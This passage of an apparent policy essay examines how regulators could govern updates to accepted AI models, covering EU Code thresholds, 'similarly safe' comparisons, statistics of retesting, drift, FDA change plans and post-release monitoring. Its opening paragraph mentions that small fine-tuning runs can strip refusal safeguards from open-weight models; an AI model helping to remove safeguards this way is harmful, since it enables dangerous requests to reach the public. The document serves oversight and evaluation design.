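The threshold is much too high, however, to serve as a test of danger. For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the amount of training data. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), someone modifying it would reach the threshold at about 5 trillion. Suppose someone instead trains the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, using 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That is 10 million tokens, or one 500,000th of the threshold. Regulators should worry about modifications this small because users could remove the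 safeguards from Meta's Llama 3 through cheap additional training.

The one-third test determines who has a provider's duties, not whether a model is safe. The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that developers should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code also requires them to test their safeguards against attacks that use further training. The baseline evaluation is therefore the right time to catch modifications that take little compute, because the laboratory can try some of them itself.

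### "Similarly safe or safer"

The Code has another way of comparing models, which can excuse a developer from external evaluation. It compares single versions, so an earlier version of the same model can serve as the standard. To be a "safe reference model" for a given risk, a version must meet three conditions under Appendix 2.1 of the European Commission's Code:

1. It went on the market before the Code's safety chapter was published in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, its risks were judged acceptable and the AI Office has received the report on it.
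2. The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies, access to resources and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models, and for other models if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

Under Appendix 2.2, the new version is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

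1. The developer has looked for ways in which the risk could lead to harm, and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
2. The new version scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant state-of-the-art lightweight benchmarks. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
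3. No known difference between the versions could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The developer must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and anything it doesn't know about the reference model. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

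The January version qualifies as a reference model. The April version probably isn't similarly safe for chemical risk, because training on scientific papers is likely to raise its chemistry scores and web search is a known difference that could help an attacker. It might still be similarly safe for manipulation. If so, the developer would need a new external evaluation of chemical risk but not of manipulation, which seems sensible.

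These criteria are the most useful of the legal tests because they cover each risk separately and consider more than computation. But developers could easily misuse the benchmark condition. If a model answers about half of 500 questions correctly, its score has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. A developer that treated any difference within that margin as negligible would find it easier to pass with a small benchmark than with a large one. The safety margin should instead make small benchmarks harder to pass, by requiring the new version to score clearly below the reference.

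The July 2025 date is another weakness. A model released before then can serve as the reference even if nobody outside the company ever evaluated it, as long as there are no other grounds for concern.

### Measuring how much behaviour has changed

A regulator could measure how differently the two versions behave, rather than rely on computation or the developer's judgement. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose two ways to do this.

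Their preferred method compares capability profiles. Evaluators give both versions tasks of graded difficulty and estimate each version's level in four broad areas of ability. They then add up the absolute differences between the levels:

*d* = |*a*₁ − *b*₁| + |*a*₂ − *b*₂| + |*a*₃ − *b*₃| + |*a*₄ − *b*₄|

Here *a* is the old version's level in each area and *b* is the new version's. If the levels go from 3.0, 4.0, 2.5 and 3.5 to 3.2, 4.0, 3.3 and 3.4, the distance is 0.2 + 0 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the distance exceeds a chosen threshold, the new version counts as a new model. A regulator could instead use the largest single difference, 0.8 in this example, but Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum because it keeps track of gradual change. For example, if two updates each raise the same ability by 0.4, the total distance is 0.8.

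The other method compares individual answers. Both versions take the same multiple-choice test, and evaluators calculate how often they agree beyond what chance would produce:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability that each version assigns to every option, but a simpler form uses only the chosen answers. Suppose both versions get 80% of four-option questions right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree about 65% of the time. If they agree 90% of the time, the simpler form gives (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71, where 1 means complete agreement. Because their overall scores are identical, a comparison of capability profiles might find no change.

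Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend the profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their broad abilities. But a safety regulator using them could miss a model that became much better at one dangerous task without changing much in any broad area. The sum also counts a lost ability the same as a gained one. And an update that stopped the model refusing dangerous requests might leave its abilities, and so its profile, unchanged. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest adding the model's tendencies to the profile but leave this for future work. Until then, a regulator would learn more by comparing the two versions' answers to a set of dangerous requests.

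The study also considers stand-ins that are easier to measure, such as the cost of a modification, the computation it took, or the amount and variety of data. None works for every change. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, uses no training data and, by the study's classification, no measurable computation. The one-third test would therefore miss it, even though it can alter the model's behaviour. Removing skills or knowledge is also much easier than adding them, so the same amount of computation can have very different effects.

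To find out which stand-ins work, researchers would have to apply one kind of modification at different strengths to several models and check whether its strength predicts the change in behaviour. For quantisation, the study suggests trying 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight on models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. Those are small, old models, so the results might not apply to current ones. The study provides a way to measure change, but it reports no experiments of its own and offers no evidence yet of how much change is dangerous. It leaves the threshold as a policy choice.

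### Why ten runs can't show a change

Any comparison between versions also needs enough trials. The AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed 3 of 10 runs and the later one completed 6 of 10. With so few runs, that difference could be due to chance.

But if both checkpoints were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 37% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 12 percentage points to a rise of 60. Even if the true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs of each version would produce a statistically significant difference only about 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the institute would have needed about 42 runs of each.

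As in a first evaluation, the developer should have to show that the model is safe. It shouldn't be enough to argue from this uncertainty that no change has been proved, because these results are consistent with even a very large increase in the model's success rate. Even if the later checkpoint had also completed 3 of 10, the success rate could still have risen by as much as 36 percentage points.

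The earlier checkpoint had already completed the task, so more runs would help only if the regulator's decision depended on how reliably the model succeeds.

### Small updates that add up

Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.4% of dangerous requests when the regulator accepts the model. The regulator allows updates without a new evaluation if the failure rate rises by no more than 0.5 percentage points. The developer then makes six updates, each adding 0.2 points.

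| Version | Failure rate | Increase since the previous version | Increase since the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 0.6% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Update 2 | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| Update 3 | 1.0% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Update 4 | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Update 5 | 1.4% | 0.2 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 6 | 1.6% | 0.2 points | 1.2 points |

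If the regulator compares each version with the one before, all six updates pass, although by the sixth the safeguard fails four times as often as it did at the start. If the regulator compares each version with the baseline, the third update exceeds the limit.

The smaller rise is also much harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, a laboratory would need about 19,500 requests for each version, compared with about 1,100 for a rise from 0.4% to 1.6%. A developer that tests each update only against the previous one could honestly report six times that it found no significant change.

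Checking an updated model against the baseline limit needn't be expensive. The limit is 0.9%, which is the original 0.4% plus the permitted 0.5 percentage points. A laboratory could send each new version about 1,600 unrelated requests and pass it if no more than eight fail. A version at the limit would pass about 5% of the time, while one as safe as the baseline would pass about 80% of the time. The third update would fail about 98% of the time. A safe version that failed by chance would get a fuller evaluation rather than be banned.

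The Code's comparison could allow the same drift. Once a version has qualified as similarly safe and completed the rest of the assessment, nothing in Appendix 2 clearly prevents it from becoming the reference for the next one. Each version could then be slightly riskier than the last, with every increase small enough to disregard. The AI Office could prevent this by requiring the reference to be a version that an outside laboratory has evaluated.

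Schnurr suggests that regulators periodically check whether a series of small updates to a high-risk system has added up to a substantial modification. That would catch drift eventually, but comparing each update with the baseline would catch it sooner. The regulator should also keep the highest acceptable failure rate fixed when a new evaluation sets a new baseline. If each new baseline allowed another 0.5 points, the failure rate could keep rising even though every update passed.

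## How long an acceptance should last

Comparing each update with the baseline stops slow drift, but any comparison can go wrong, and a regulator that accepts many versions has many chances to make a mistake. In the earlier example of 1,000 submitted models, requiring one evaluation led the regulator to accept 20 unsafe models, or 2% of submissions. If a developer releases twelve versions a year and each has a 2% chance of being a false acceptance, the chance of at least one during the year is

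1 − 0.98^12 = 0.215

or about 22%, if the errors are unrelated. With two evaluations of each version, the earlier example gave a false acceptance rate of 0.4%.

| Versions a year | Chance of a false acceptance, one evaluation each | Chance of a false acceptance, two evaluations each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 8% | 1.6% |
| 12 | 22% | 4.7% |
| 52 | 65% | 19% |

If the laboratory's method has a blind spot that affects every version alike, the chance of any false acceptance that year is only 2%. But when one happens, all twelve versions are unsafe. The regulator therefore accepts an average of 0.24 unsafe versions a year, the same as when errors are independent.

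The 22% figure is probably too high for small updates, because it is based on the assumption that each update is as likely to be unsafe as a new model. If only 1% of updates are unsafe instead of 10%, a year with one new model and eleven updates has about a 4% chance of a false acceptance, which is still twice the chance for the new model alone.

### Release pace and testing time

A developer that releases twelve versions a year puts out a new one about every 21 business days. The EU's Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most outside evaluations. A laboratory that started on the day of release and took 20 business days would finish about a day before the next version replaced the one it had tested.

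Shorter tests can keep up with frequent changes to a model, but they may cover less. SecureBio, for example, narrowed its assessment of OpenAI's Astra to fit four business days. Full official reviews take longer. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a median review time of 162 days for the 168 devices authorised in 2024, long enough for a product that changed every month to change five times.

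Twelve versions a year is an assumption, and the right number depends on how many small changes count as new versions. But Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A regulator can't retest everything that often, so it needs rules for when an acceptance lapses.

### A plan of changes agreed in advance

A regulator can approve some changes before the developer makes them. Since December 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device change it without a new application if the change follows a plan that the FDA has already authorised. The current advice for AI devices is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which reissued guidance from December 2024. Under the 2024 text, the FDA expects the process to work like this:

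1. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device. The plan should contain only a limited number of specific changes.
2. The FDA reviews every planned change and authorises the plan together with the device. If it isn't satisfied with the plan, it may authorise the device alone.
3. When the maker later makes a planned change, it tests the new version against pass marks fixed in the plan. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest one.
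4. If the new version passes, the maker documents the change, informs users as needed and releases the update without another FDA review.
5. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change. It may repeat the test if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan.

A maker that departs from the plan will probably need a new authorisation for any significant change. If it releases the change without one, the device is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop the sales.

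American law also limits how far devices can drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, without any changes made under the plan.

An AI regulator could use the same three-part plan for a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents.

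| Part of the plan | For a medical device | For a nerve agent filter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes, how often they will happen and whether software makes them automatically | Monthly retraining on newly discovered attacks, with no change to the model behind the filter |
| Modification protocol | Data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and update procedures | 1,600 unrelated requests from an outside laboratory, with no more than eight failures |
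| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of the changes, and ways to reduce the risks | Better protection against new attacks, but a risk of blocking legitimate chemistry |

Article 43(4) of the AI Act similarly exempts a change to a high-risk system from a new conformity assessment if the provider planned the change and documented it in the initial assessment. Recital 128 applies this rule to systems that keep learning after sale.

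*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. This matters most when the provider assesses its own system. The company behind the hiring program in the last section could write a vague plan, approve it and then decide that an update complied with it. In the United States, the FDA at least has to approve the plan before the maker can use it.

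Plans can also fail because a developer tries too often. Suppose a version at the danger limit passes the agreed test 5% of the time. If a developer tests twelve such versions, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. The regulator should therefore require a record of every attempt and limit how many the developer may make before an outsider investigates.

### How change plans have worked for devices

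Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one device that has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update for which the makers used different patients for training and for the final test. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out.

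Using the original targets protects overall accuracy from the slow decline described in the last section. But for subgroups of patients, the plan compared results with those of the previous version. If later updates do the same, accuracy for a subgroup such as older patients could fall a little each time, even though the overall figures stay above their targets.

Change plans can save makers a lot of time. In 2024, the median review took 151 days for devices cleared through the usual American route, which compares a new device with an existing one. A maker that releases three updates under its plan could avoid three such reviews.

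Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, are less enthusiastic. They point out that a plan covers only changes the maker can foresee when it applies, and that innovative AI often changes in unforeseen ways. They also report that how freely American makers can update their devices depends on what the regulator will accept. Cobbaert works for the device maker Philips, which would benefit from more freedom, but plans really are limited to foreseeable changes. The EU proposed adding change plans to its medical device law in December 2025, and the proposal was still under negotiation in late August 2026.

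The Fibresolve update shows that a maker can follow a plan in practice. Neither the update nor the comment by Freyer and colleagues shows whether patients do better or worse when makers update devices this way.

Changes to general-purpose models are harder to plan for. According to Wilson Sonsini's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, the FDA's draft for devices in general treats a change as unsuitable for a plan if it needs new clinical data or adds a new patient population. Training a language model on a new subject seems similar, because it can produce abilities that the original tests didn't cover. A change plan therefore suits changes to a filter much better than further training of the model.

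### Expiry dates and fixed cycles

An expiry date forces a reassessment even if nobody has noticed a problem. Article 44 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, limits a notified body's certificate to five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed sensitive uses. The notified body can extend it by up to the same length after reassessing the system. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body can suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time.

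A four-year certificate is long for software that changes every month, since it could cover 48 versions. Most systems in the listed sensitive areas are assessed by their own makers, so they never get a certificate and have no expiry date.

The cycle for the most capable general-purpose models is much shorter. Under Measure 7.6 of the European Commission's Code, a developer must send the AI Office an updated report on them at least every six months, unless one of these exceptions applies:

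- The model's capabilities, tendencies and access to resources haven't changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

The update must be based on a full risk assessment, but the developer can reuse any earlier part that is still appropriate, so a new report doesn't always contain a new outside evaluation. If the risks are no longer acceptable, the developer has the same duties as after a bad result before release. But nothing lapses automatically if the report is late or weak.

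The exception for an upcoming release saves work on a model that the developer is about to replace. But the measure has no rule for a delayed launch, or for an old model that stays on sale after the new one is released. A regulator could fix this by ending the exception after 30 days.

Fixed cycles are slow to catch problems that arise between tests. If a hidden fault is equally likely to appear at any time, it will exist for an average of three months before the next evaluation under a six-monthly cycle, or six months under a yearly one, such as the one for audits in Illinois. If each evaluation independently has a 20% chance of missing the fault, the average time to detection under the six-monthly cycle rises to four and a half months. If the laboratory repeats a method that can't detect the fault, its evaluations will never find it.

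A developer that knows its renewal dates can also make its riskiest change just after one. The regulator could discourage this by choosing some dates at random, as long as it gives laboratories enough notice to book staff.

### Retesting on a trigger

A trigger is an important event that starts a new evaluation, such as one of the Measure 7.6 grounds listed in the last section. These grounds include serious incidents and better test methods, so a model may need retesting even if nobody has changed it.

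If a deliberate change triggers the assessment, the developer must complete it in full before release. For other triggers, the developer only has to finish "within a reasonable amount of time", with no fixed number of days.

The Code's incident rules are more precise. A developer must normally send its first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved in an incident: two for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to people's health, their rights, property or the environment. A regulator could also set a retesting deadline for each type of incident, since a quick report is less useful if the new evaluation takes months to start.

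Developers also need triggers for changes whose effects they don't yet know. The Code requires lighter tests, such as automated evaluations, at points the developer chooses in advance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer, would run them:

- each time effective compute (a measure of training effort) doubles
- after each phase of further training
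- before more teams get access to the model
- before the model gets new tools
- before the model runs significant operations inside the company
- when benchmarks show new abilities

How well this system works depends on the light tests. If they flag half of all dangerous changes and the full evaluation then catches 80% of those, together they catch only 40%. The developer also decides whether a change is material, and may prefer to find that it isn't. The AI Office can check the developer's reasons. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says the Commission's powers to request information, get access to models and order recalls start on August 2, 2026. But officials can't ask why a change wasn't tested if they don't know about it.

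A simple remedy is to have developers log every change to the model, its tools or its safeguards, including the ones they consider harmless. The regulator could then pick a few of the supposedly harmless ones at random and have a laboratory test them.

### Monitoring after release

Monitoring can cover the time between evaluations. The European Commission's Code asks developers to consider methods such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find faults, privacy-preserving logs, and searches of public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. The developer does most of this work and interprets the results.

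Brundage and colleagues propose checking things more often the faster they change. Auditors might review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use automated checks for a model's everyday behaviour and settings. They also propose "live certification", in which a certificate names the model version, the safety settings and the way customers get access. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until the change was reviewed. They acknowledge that there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

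Automated checks can find a broken safeguard quickly. Suppose a program sends the customer version 100 unrelated dangerous requests a day. If an update raises the failure rate to 1%, the program has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer within three days. If the rate rises to only 0.1%, the program needs about 30 days to have the same chance. Experts would have to write new requests regularly, because the developer could otherwise train its filter on the old ones.

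Finding real misuse is harder because it is rare. Suppose users send 100 million requests a day, and ten of them are serious attempts to make a weapon. A monitor that catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000 would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and staff would have to find the nine real attempts among them.

Monitoring also finds some problems only after the harm has happened, so it suits harms that start small and can be reversed, such as a drop in a hiring program's fairness. It is much less useful for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't see how people use their copies and can't take the copies back. A regulator should never accept such a model on the promise that monitoring will catch what the evaluation missed.

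### Scarce evaluators and urgent fixes

Developers can fairly object that constant retesting would overload the few people qualified to do it. If one team spends 20 business days testing each of twelve versions for one risk, it is busy for 240 days, nearly the whole working year. The Code names four risks that every developer must assess, so each developer would need four teams. Ten developers would need 40 teams, and NPR's source estimated that the field has a few dozen organisations.

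This is a good argument against repeating the full evaluation for every version, but not against checking updates. Many updates need only an automated comparison with the baseline for the risks they could affect. Embedded evaluators could also save time, because they already have access and know how the company works.

A more worrying objection is that retesting discourages safety fixes. A developer that must wait four weeks to repair a filter may leave a known flaw in place in the meantime, or avoid looking for flaws.

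Suppose, as an invented example, that users send 1,000 dangerous requests a day, the filter lets 5% through, and a fix should cut that to 0.1%. Waiting 28 days for an outside evaluation would allow 1,400 harmful answers. Shipping the fix at once would allow 28 over the same period if it works. If there is a 10% chance that the fix backfires and doubles the failure rate, the expected number is about 305. Waiting would be better only if the fix were at least about as likely to backfire as to work.

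So urgent fixes should usually ship first, with the outside test afterwards. The Code seems to allow this, even though Measure 7.6 has no separate exception for urgent fixes. If a newly discovered vulnerability undermines the developer's case for accepting the risk, the new report is due within a "reasonable amount of time". If the developer's own change undermines that case, the full assessment must come before release. A careful lawyer might still worry that a large fix counts as such a change, so the AI Office should say clearly that it doesn't.

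To prevent abuse, a regulator could set these conditions:

- The fix only restricts the model, for example by tightening a filter, switching off a tool or returning to an earlier accepted version.
- The developer notifies the regulator on the day it ships the fix.
- The developer keeps the old version so that a laboratory can compare the two.
- An outside test starts within ten business days.
- If the test doesn't happen or the fix fails it, the developer suspends the affected feature.

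A developer shouldn't be able to call an update a safety fix if it also adds new abilities to the model. If a single harmful answer could contribute to mass deaths, a quick patch may not be enough. Switching off the affected feature until the test is complete would be safer, though it would inconvenience legitimate users.

### How much to test before release

None of the rules above determines how much of the testing should happen before the model's first release. A year's plan for one model with twelve versions might look like this:

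| Work by outside evaluators | Team-days a year |
|---|---|
| First release: four risks, 20 days each | 80 |
| Eleven updates: two days each, mostly automated checks | 22 |
| Two full retests of a single risk, after a trigger or at a six-month deadline | 40 |
| Total | 142 |

About 56% of the work comes before the first release. The total is less than a sixth of the 960 team-days needed to evaluate every version fully for all four risks. Ten developers would need about six teams instead of 40. The plan depends on my assumption that two full retests a year are enough. A model with several serious incidents would need more.

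Doing a little over half of the testing before acceptance seems a reasonable starting point for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, since the developer can still correct or withdraw it. If anyone can download the weights, nearly all the testing should come before acceptance, including tests of what the model can do after cheap further training. For a hiring program, a larger share of the testing could come later, because some unfair results appear only when people apply for real jobs.

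The developer should still set aside the money for later tests before release. Like the makers of drugs approved on a single trial, it has little to gain from testing a product that already sells. If it pays for the year's evaluations in advance, it can't save money by skipping them. The regulator could also have the acceptance lapse automatically if a required report doesn't arrive, so that keeping the model on the market requires action from the developer rather than an overworked official.
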